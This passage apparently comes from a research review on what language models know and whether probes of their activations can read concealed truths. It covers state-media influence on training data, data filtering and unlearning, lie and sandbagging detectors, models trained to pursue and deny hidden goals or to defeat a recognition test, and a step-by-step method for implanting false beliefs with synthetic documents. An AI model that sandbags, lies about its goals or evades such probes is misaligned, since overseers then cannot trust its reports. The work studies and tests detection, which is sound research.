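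Governments also shape training text, often just by publishing a lot of it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2026) compared Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, with material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

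The researchers gave the open model Llama-2-13B further training on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had made no difference. The effect carried over to other languages. Commercial models show a matching pattern, with nine human raters judging the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Developers don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to confirm the cause, and the researchers describe their wider comparison of 37 countries as correlational. In a 2026 follow-up, co-author Solomon Messing found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper.

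Text can favour one side of a dispute without stating anything false, but a model that has read mostly that side may record its account as what happened. This risk varies greatly by language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media in a widely used web collection. Among English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The recent jump came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web pages, and all state media together made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025. In Uyghur, by contrast, state media supplied 17.8% of pages, and more than half of those, or about one in ten of all Uyghur pages, came from controlled outlets.

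*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of the training data. They argue that Russian-language pages on certain topics agree because the law suppresses other views. If so, their agreement is no better evidence than the agreement between the copied websites.

### Leaving a subject out

Developers sometimes want a model to lack certain facts, especially if it is an open model, which anyone can download and modify. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of documents. On a biology test that scored four possible answers separately, the unfiltered model answered 36.3% of questions correctly and the filtered one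 24.4%, about the same as guessing. Average scores for general knowledge fell by only half a percentage point.

The filtered model still scored 35.4% on an ordinary multiple-choice test, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered one. It may have reached that score without knowing the subject. In the original version of the test, choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, and the researchers could not be sure they had removed every such clue.

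They also gave the models further training on unrelated Wikipedia text. Some unfiltered models had been treated after their original training to suppress the dangerous knowledge, and in these models it quickly came back. The Wikipedia text can hardly have taught them the subject, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. The filtered models learned nothing about the subject from this training. Unrelated training is therefore a useful test of whether a record is suppressed or missing, because it can undo suppression but can't supply a fact the model never had. The filtered models could still use the information when given a passage containing it.

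It is harder to say whether later training on the subject restores the record, because studies measure recovery differently. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from the training data of a small model trained on Wikipedia. It needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 13 million for a model that had learned biology and then had it suppressed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with a billion weights, which then needed only about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

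Prediction scores average over every word, so a model can improve a lot by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers. The last figure therefore doesn't show that the model learned medicine from a thick book's worth of text. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so it didn't have much of a head start on that style. In the biology experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia article that the researchers used for the test, so its score was harder to match. Neither measure shows how many individual facts came back.

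Further training can fill in what a model's original training data left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. A model trained without viral proteins was noticeably worse at predicting the results of experiments on viruses. After it trained on the withheld sequences, no measurable gap remained.

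It is also hard to be sure that a record is missing, since facts turn up in documents about other things. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that removing whole medical documents slowed their largest models' learning of medicine about 30-fold, while removing individual medical words and phrases wherever they occurred slowed it more than 7,000-fold. Much of what a model knows about a subject may therefore come from passing mentions in documents about other things.

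O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers to include errors, and added these papers to the last phase of training. This did not suppress knowledge of the subject any better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the test of true facts. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the field's vocabulary from the papers to help them guess, and that the scattered, unrelated errors did not form a coherent false belief. Researchers who implant beliefs on purpose use documents that are consistent with one another.

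This is mildly reassuring about the growing amount of machine-written text on the web, since random mistakes may partly cancel out, though consistent ones won't. If one model has learned the date as 1931 and people publish its answers, the next model's training data will contain more pages with that date, although nobody has checked it again.

### Whether models keep track of sources

A careful historian would trust the 1913 newspaper over the websites, and models show a preference a little like this. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied what happens when some sources in the training data are more reliable than others. *Out-of-Context Abduction* summarises this line of work as showing that models learn more from sources that the rest of their training data supports than from sources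 it contradicts.

In this setting, though, a reliable source is one that agrees with the other training text. This works well when the other text is right. But when a hundred websites have copied a wrong date, the website that started the error looks more reliable than the newspaper that printed the correct one.

Trusting a source is also different from recording which source a claim came from. Training adjusts the same weights for every document without labeling each adjustment with its source. A model may learn that a newspaper reported something if the text says so, but otherwise nothing in the training task requires it to retain the year and website a claim came from.

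Most research on this asks the simpler question of whether an answer came from a document in the prompt or from what the model learned in training. Supplied documents can change answers. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examined whether models can identify where an answer came from. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the accompanying document supports this or is irrelevant, but it attributes the answer to the document in the first case and to its own knowledge in the second. The researchers found information about the source in the internal states that the model had saved while processing the question and answer. Altering those states changed both the source the model reported and the source it drew on when answering,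 which suggests that the model does not simply make up its report afterwards.

Detecting the source from outside is less reliable. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tested an internal signal meant to reveal when a model is relying on memory. The signal's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.97 on passages from books, but roughly chance (0.48 to 0.55) on another collection.

People confuse sources too, like the imagined shop clerk who mistook a face from the newspaper for a face from the shop. But a person's memory of seeing something can differ from a memory of hearing about it, as the scans of visual and auditory areas suggested. A witness can sometimes recall, when an interviewer asks, that a detail came from the paper. A language model gets both the newspaper and the copied websites as tokens. If it learned 1931 from the websites, it may have kept only the year, and then the only way to identify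 those websites is to search the training text.

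## Models that hold the truth but do not state it

Reading a model's internal representations is most likely to recover a truth when the model holds that truth but does not state it. You cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model holds the truth, so testing a reading method on such cases requires separate evidence that it does. That evidence usually comes from another situation in which the same model gives the right answer.

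### Models trained to keep something back

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. The correct answers showed that the models could solve such questions. Probes trained only on prompts where the model was truthful still worked quite well on prompts where it was not, especially in the middle layers. Probes trained on easy questions also worked on harder ones, which matters because people can only label questions they can answer themselves. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, describes these models as an early analogue of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

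An overseer of a quirky model knows which question to ask. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) looked for secrets that the overseer would have to name without a list of options. They trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo, each with its own secret word. In the training conversations, a game master gives hints about a word such as "smile" and rejects the player's wrong guesses. The word never appears, so the model has to infer it.

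The evidence that the models had done so came from their new hints. For 95% of the models, a separate model that read the hints named the secret at least once in ten attempts.

Cywiński and colleagues tried two internal methods. The *logit lens* takes activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final layer into probabilities for the next word. At layer 32, "smile" could have a high probability even as the model wrote a hint that avoided it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. With one guess per response, each method found the secret at least once in ten responses for 35% of the models. With five guesses, the logit lens succeeded for 75% and the autoencoder for 55%.

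Asking for the word directly never worked, and prompts written to trick the model worked only 17.5% of the time. Another text-only method, playing three rounds and then beginning the model's reply with "My secret word is", got 70% of the models to reveal the word. The separate model that only read the hints beat every internal method. The experiment is good evidence that internal methods can find a secret, but they weren't needed here because a model can't give useful hints without leaking information. Cywiński and colleagues expect guessing from hints to help much less against a model that is actively concealing a goal.

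### A concealed information test for models

Dingeto's own experiments adapt the concealed information test, with the answer options of a multiple-choice question in place of the stolen ring and the irrelevant items, and activations in place of the brain's electrical response:

1. The model answers questions with no reason to hide anything, and the researcher keeps those it gets right. These answers are the evidence that the model knows.
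2. For each question, the researcher saves the activations above the last token of every option, then subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one.
3. The average of these differences over many questions is a direction, w, that points from "not recognised" towards "recognised".
4. The model then conceals what it knows. On a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along w counts as the one the model recognises.

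When the researcher told eight models from five families to answer against their knowledge, this reading picked out the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models did not know, it picked the right answer 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ten questions the model knew were enough to find a good direction for Gemma 2 9B.

When a question has only two options, a probe can find the right answer by detecting which one the model is about to give and choosing the other. One such probe scored 0.985 but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The reading described above still worked under the same change. It also seems to measure something the model uses, because adding w to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

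The method also worked on two models that other researchers had built. It found the hidden answers 93% of the time in a model that gave good answers only after a password, and 90% of the time in one that had undergone *circuit-breaking*, which disrupts a model's output on dangerous subjects.

*Unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove knowledge of a subject, gave a very different result. One version lowered recognition from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. Dingeto treats this as erasure because no prompt brings the knowledge back, but accepts that light retraining can restore some of it. O'Brien and colleagues had seen suppressed knowledge return after training on unrelated Wikipedia text. A low reading therefore means that the activations do not carry the answer in a form this method can use, though the weights may still contain it.

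A model can also learn to defeat the test. Dingeto trained a model to sandbag while keeping its recognition signal low. That signal fell to the level seen for questions the model didn't know, even though the model could still answer correctly when the prompt included its trigger.

### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls a statement a *knowing falsehood* if the model making it believes it to be false, and accepts three kinds of evidence of that belief. The conversation may contain the truth, for example in the output of a tool the model has just used. The model may state the truth when the researchers remove some pressure or incentive to say otherwise. Or the model may have had training in which it could do well only by learning the fact.

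The first kind is the easiest to collect in bulk. The researchers assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half contain a knowing falsehood that a careful reader could identify from the text. They trained several probes on these conversations, from simple linear ones to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens together. To use a probe, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model's answer, then compare the probe's scores with "Yes" and with "No" filled in as the reply.

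The probes did well at catching software agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their ordinary one. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. But reading a model's internals has a much clearer advantage when the text alone isn't enough to determine the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested three such cases.

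**Hinted answers.** The researchers kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint towards another answer and collected responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, along with responses to the same question that didn't. For Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion weights, the best probe distinguished the two almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence of a withheld truth than it looks, because the hint may change which answer the model represents as correct. The added question asked whether the model would have given the same answer without help, so a good score shows that the model registers the hint's influence, but not that it still represents its first answer as correct.

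**Censored topics.** Models developed in China gave both false and truthful answers to 90 politically sensitive questions, and a model from another developer labeled each answer as true or false. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. A model trained on a lot of state media could have a distorted record of these events, and its false answers would then match that record. But the probes were trained on other subjects, using false answers that contradicted the model's own record, so their success suggests that these models mostly had the truth recorded.

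**Hidden goals.** Eight models had learned to pursue a secret goal, such as inventing citations on questions about AI safety, and to deny it. Whether the same denial is a lie or honest depends on which model gives it. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that was meant to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not have believed it had the goal. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of its bad behaviour.

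A method that takes much less compute did about as well on hidden goals. Without training a probe, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the transformer probe. Whether the model had lied affected the probability it gave to admitting a lie, even when it did not admit one.

Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute with less encouraging results. Across 31 models instructed to lie, four detectors performed better on more capable models. But on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or answer probabilities performed much worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more varied training data and more flexible probes, which may explain their better results. Still,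 the disagreement is recent, and one success does not settle it.

### Errors that stated confidence misses

A model can also fail to report a problem in its own working. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five models arithmetic problems with several steps and silently replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, such as a total of 49 eggs for four boxes of 12. A linear probe distinguished the altered problems from their correct versions with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model, and still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from its training data.

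The models' words gave almost no sign of this. The four models without extended reasoning never hedged in 258 attempts each. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave extreme values, and answers with very high scores were wrong about as often as answers with very low ones.

The researchers knew where the error was because they had put it there, but their main evidence that the models had registered it is the probe itself. That makes the case for a withheld truth weaker here than in the Taboo game, where the models' hints provided independent evidence. Although the probe detected the error accurately, it was at chance, between 0.47 and 0.53, when Goel and colleagues used it to predict whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer. Replacing the faulty step made the probe fire much less often but did not make the answers more accurate. An overseer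 using the probe would learn that something in the conversation was wrong, but not which final answers to distrust.

### How a probe can fail while the truth is readable

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a failure that could easily mislead an overseer. In its experimental game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. After training with rewards, Gemma 2 9B gave rivals the wrong answer in every trial tested. It must have had the correct bit, because guessing would have produced the right answer about half the time.

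Now suppose the overseer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. This is a natural choice, since an overseer who has not yet caught a model lying has no labelled lies to train on. There are four possible situations:

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes | Score if the probe tracks the bit | Score if it tracks the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
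| Ally | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Low | High |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | High | Low |

For allies, the bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so nothing in the training data determines which of them the probe will track. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. For rivals they are always opposites, which gives an exact relation between two ways of grading the same probe:

AUROC against the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC against the truth

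To see why, take three rival trials where the bit is 1 and two where it is 0, which gives six pairs with one trial of each kind. Suppose the trial with bit 1 gets the higher score in only one pair. The AUROC against the truth is then 1/6, or about 0.17. If we grade against the prescribed answer instead, the trials with bit 0 are the positive cases. The same scores are right in the other five pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the probe is a good one for the prescribed answer even though it looks terrible as a truth probe.

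At the model's final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 against the truth when tested on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them when the model lied. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

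An overseer can't fix the first probe by reversing its scores, because that would make it wrong about allies. A perfect score on honest examples also doesn't guarantee a good probe. In another test with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on allies but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

These results come from a very simple game, and the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu also tested a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe then stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which makes copying unlikely. However, no model in that version lied reliably. The bit that the probe reads also may not control the model's answer. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the successful probe's direction made at most two of 1,000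 answers truthful.

This is another reason not to take a failed reading as proof that a record is missing. The overseer should first check whether the training examples separated the truth from other things the probe might have learned, such as the answer somebody wanted, but the best check requires examples already labelled as lies.

### Role-play

What counts as a withheld truth is less clear when a model is playing a character. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their eight models to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the prompt described the user as a business customer. The model denied this goal to everyone. The probe classified 94% of the denials to business customers as false, but only 2% of those to free-service customers. The researchers suggest the character the model adopts for customers on the free service might be said to believe its denial.

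Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with historical characters. A model playing Darwin might assert that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", as many people in Darwin's time believed. The researchers compared false statements that each of 15 characters would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Modern models are trained on modern science, so the researchers knew what the models would normally say about such claims and wanted to find out whether playing the character changed that. They used truth probes, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, and also challenged the models to defend the claims or reason from them.

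A prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, with little change in how it represented the facts. Deeper training had more effect:

| Training | Rise in the probe score of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| *Open Character Training*, which also trains the model on the character's values and descriptions of itself | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
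| *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly in general | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough. Still, if a model keeps Darwin's voice but stops endorsing the aether under mild questioning, its record of modern knowledge is probably intact, even though its answers in character don't state it. The deeper kinds of training seem to have begun to change the record itself, though the false claims still scored far from the average for true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may respond partly to how plausible or coherent a statement sounds.

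The probe's output and the model's answer may also have separate causes. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also moved towards "true" on these statements, which might suggest that the prompt had changed what the models believed.

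Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations. If the character had changed the answers by changing what the model represented as true along those directions, the effect should mostly have disappeared, but it shrank by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the point where the model produces its answer tracked that answer closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The working definition of belief used here requires the model's outputs to depend on the feature, so the change in the probe's score is not enough to show a change of belief. Ghosh is less sure about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes, so the answers could still depend on truth information that such probes miss.

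### Establishing what a model believes

All of these experiments depend on labels for what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such labels are often doubtful, partly because a false answer can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator without any view of what the predator thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers after a particular name may be doing something equally simple. It may even have learned that the name changes which answer is right. If so, the quirky models were not withholding anything when the prompt contained "Bob", although the probes' success suggests that they still computed the ordinary answer.

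Fiction causes a different problem, because an author whose character lies is not trying to deceive the reader. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to decide whether to tell the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with the president, so it was apparently writing a scene.

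A prompt meant only to give a model a reason to lie can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying so under ordinary questioning, and they concluded that it had probably come to believe it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If a researcher had first established that Gemini knew its own name and then labelled its later answer a lie, a lie detector that correctly classified the answer as honest would have been marked wrong.

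The usual way to check a belief is to ask about it in several ways. That works poorly on a model that lies consistently, so researchers have to rely on what it says in other situations, where its beliefs may be different. Smith and colleagues point out that training a model to lie does not avoid this difficulty, because someone still has to establish what the trained model believes.

Cooney and colleagues found that many existing models of this kind fail that check. They built 13 new ones and confirmed each hidden belief by finding it in the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and by testing whether it carried over to new tasks. This is an improvement, but it selects for beliefs that a model writes down. The most successful detector in their study was a judge that read the written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and they attribute part of its success to this selection.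 An overseer would most need an internal reading for a model that never writes its belief down, but the reading is also hardest to check on such a model.

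## Models given false beliefs on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of the argument over what a model believes by choosing the belief themselves. If they train a model until it treats a falsehood as true, they know the fact, the falsehood and how the model learned the falsehood, whereas no overseer of an ordinary model knows all three. The researchers can then look for anything in the model's behaviour or activations that still reveals that the belief is false.

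The usual technique is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which Wang, Griffin and colleagues described in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). It further trains a finished model on thousands of generated documents that treat a false claim as established, and it implanted all but the most implausible claims they tried. Six months later, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) refined the technique and tested the results much more thoroughly. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) still mostly followed that version.

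### How to implant a falsehood

One of the false claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues implant such a claim as follows:

1. They start from an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. In the cake account, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
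2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then proposes specific documents of each kind and writes them.
3. A language model criticises and revises each document.
4. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
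5. They train the model to predict this text, much as in its original training, but don't train it to produce the marker.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so the model is trained on about 20 million tokens for each claim. Generating them costs about $80. Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more than the 250 that planted a trigger phrase in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But most of these claims had to replace something the model had already learned.

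The main experiments implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims came in four grades, two of which depend on the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training text ends.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
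| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Assad failed in December 2024 | Nothing about the event |

The cake claim counts as egregious. Plausibility, measured by the probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false answer, accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

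For comparison, the researchers tried two other methods. One states the claim in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The other, AlphaEdit, directly alters the weights that seem to hold a particular fact.

### The cake claim under test

Slocum and colleagues use *belief depth* to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the original training. They look at whether the model uses the claim, maintains it when challenged, and represents it in its activations the same way it represents known truths.

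To test whether the cake model would use its false belief, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and build a web page with a recipe. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning a baking temperature. In a harder test, they asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The summary by Slocum and colleagues includes an estimate in which the model relied on 450°F. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

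Across the 24 claims, both fine-tuned and prompted models used the falsehoods in this indirect way, although they used egregious claims less in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact and leaving the rest alone. When the researchers still generated 40,000 documents but from fewer distinct prompts, models repeated the claim just as readily when asked directly but used it much less in indirect reasoning.

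In one test, the prompt included the statement "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to answer from common sense. This lowered belief in the false claims substantially in prompted models but only slightly in fine-tuned ones. A prompted model that had been reporting that the Kansas amendment passed now correctly answered that voters had defeated it. The fine-tuned model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

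In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns arguing against the claim and pointing out contradictions. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their beliefs, and some tried to persuade Claude, though they struggled more with some of the egregious claims. They also kept the claim when confronted with outside facts that conflicted with it, often giving a vague answer about nuance that accepted both the claim and the facts. So a model can keep a false belief even when related facts would let a careful reader infer the truth.

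The models could sometimes identify their implanted claims as false. When the researchers showed a model a passage containing its implanted claim and asked what was false in it, belief in egregious claims fell substantially, while belief in more plausible claims fell much less. Attributing the passage to a different model helped in some cases. The model trained on the false law of gravity used an inverse cube when solving physics problems, but could identify the same law as false when asked to criticise a text. Models also tended to give up egregious claims when shown the full true and false accounts side by side.

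An overseer could try the criticism test without knowing the truth. But asking for criticism implies that something in the passage is wrong, so the overseer would also need to know how often the request leads a model to reject a true statement. Showing both accounts is less useful because someone must already know the true one.

The gravity example also shows why it can be misleading to ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether a model believes a claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some of the earlier work by Wang and colleagues. It argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, and that the main difficulty is measuring these tendencies.

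### Thinking for longer

More reasoning might have helped, since a model that knows a lot about cakes could use that knowledge to correct itself. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, including the one about cakes, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to imagine spending up to a full working day on it. They also forced it to use a fixed number of reasoning tokens. In every version, they told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent with other facts.

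None of this consistently reduced the model's false beliefs, even when it wrote up to about 1,200 tokens. Beyond that length, it only repeated itself. In one example, it wrote nearly 1,000 tokens about cakes, mentioned that 350°F was common advice, compared that with 450°F, and settled on 450°F.

Models switched between the true and false claims during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When they did, they usually moved towards the truth if the false claim was egregious and towards the falsehood if it was plausible. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little reason to question firmly held beliefs, so a model trained to question them might perform better.

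The cake example is encouraging in one respect, because the false record had not erased the correct temperature, 350°F, much as the original detail often survived in people who had been misled about a slide show. But the model treated 350°F as a popular mistake, so someone reading its reasoning would find both temperatures and still need outside evidence to choose between them.

### Belief or pretence

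A model that kept its claim through all of this might only be pretending to believe it. To test this, the researchers told a model that had not been fine-tuned to pretend that a false claim was true. It kept up the pretence on direct questions but dropped it when asked to scrutinise its answers. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model also endorsed subtle and before-cutoff claims much less often than the fine-tuned model did. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does more than teach a model to pretend.

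The fine-tuned model's belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. But a search that returned the false account had about as strong an effect on a model without the fine-tuning, which had previously answered correctly. Both models were following an authoritative page, so the first result is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model recognised the truth.

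### What an ordinary truth probe reads

The behavioural tests suggest that the cake model has a distorted record, so an accurate reading of its activations should give false answers, and it mostly does.

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on activations from layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-weight model, using 200 statements that put real people, places and organisations into the right or wrong category. They checked that it also worked on the simple true and false statements of Marks and Tegmark. They turned each question about an implanted claim into two statements, one with the true answer and one with the false. They counted the probe as wrong only if it rated both statements incorrectly, which for the cake meant rating 450°F true and 350°F false.

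The probe had a high error rate on most of the false claims, but not on the most egregious ones. An overseer who used it to check the model's answers would usually have read the same falsehood from the activations.

The same probe also rated false answers as true in prompted models, although those models abandoned the false beliefs under pressure. This is possibly because the probe read activations at the end of a multiple-choice answer, where it is hard to separate whether the answer is true from whether the model would give it. A prompted model would give the false answer, so the probe would rate that answer true. When the instructions warned the models that they had learned something false, the probe's scores fell more for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones, in line with their behaviour.

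The probe's scores also depended on the format of the text. On ordinary chat exchanges, it gave the implanted claims more moderate scores, but these are harder to interpret because the probe made many errors on the unmodified model in this format.

### A probe trained to find the implants

A general truth probe might miss a difference that a more specialised one could find. The researchers therefore tried to build a probe that would catch implanted falsehoods. They used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and worked as follows:

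1. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model, using the same kind of documents for both. They added 20 facts that they had not implanted.
2. They trained a linear probe on layer 15 to distinguish true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics.
3. They tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated the process with a different topic left out.

The true implants are an important control because they require the probe to separate false implants from true ones. Without them, the probe could learn to classify anything that seemed to come from the synthetic documents as false.

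This probe identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Removing the true implants let the probe also use signs of synthetic training, and it then caught more of the before-cutoff claims. Two before-cutoff claims and all the after-cutoff ones still largely passed as true.

The result shows that some distorted records can be told apart from genuine knowledge. It is also the clearest case so far in which reading a model's internal representations could warn an overseer about a false belief the model defends. There are three reasons to be cautious about relying on it.

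The most serious limitation is that the researchers had labels. For each test, the probe had already been trained on 19 other falsehoods that the same people had implanted in the same model by the same method. An overseer looking for unknown errors has no such examples. Training a probe on errors that people have already caught would help only if the remaining errors left similar signs.

The probe may also have detected peculiarities of the synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into recognisable features. Some of these concerned false statements and conspiracy theories. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to words suggesting that something was normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, presumably because a writer explaining that cakes need 450°F presents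 it as a discovery. A probe that picks up this tone can identify an implanted falsehood even if the model doesn't treat the claim as false. A local website that states a wrong date without comment would not have this tone.

Detecting the altered record does not recover the original. If the probe rates "450°F" false, the overseer learns only that the baking temperature needs checking.

Slocum and colleagues describe the missed claims as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, but their evidence is that probes trained on 59 topics failed on a 60th. A nonlinear probe, or one with more training data, might do better.

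### Whether the source of a claim matters

Some models seem to learn more from reliable sources, but Slocum and colleagues found that attributing a claim to a distinguished institution didn't make it easier to implant. Their documents worked equally well whether they attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, attributed them to believable fictional ones, or left out every affiliation. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

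When the researchers revised poor documents, making them agree with the underlying account and state the claim more clearly helped most. Making them look more realistic helped much less.

They also labelled the documents as false. One notice said that the document was synthetic and had been put into training data to make models believe something false. Another listed which parts were untrue. The notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. Only training on conversations in which the model was told to *pretend* that the claim was true prevented belief in claims of every grade.

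This is consistent with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' findings, because the researchers here changed only how credible a document looked, not how well its source agreed with other training text. Still, it suggests that a model may not discount a dubious website on its own. It may correctly classify a kind of page as unreliable and still learn the date that the page gives.

### Traces of recent training

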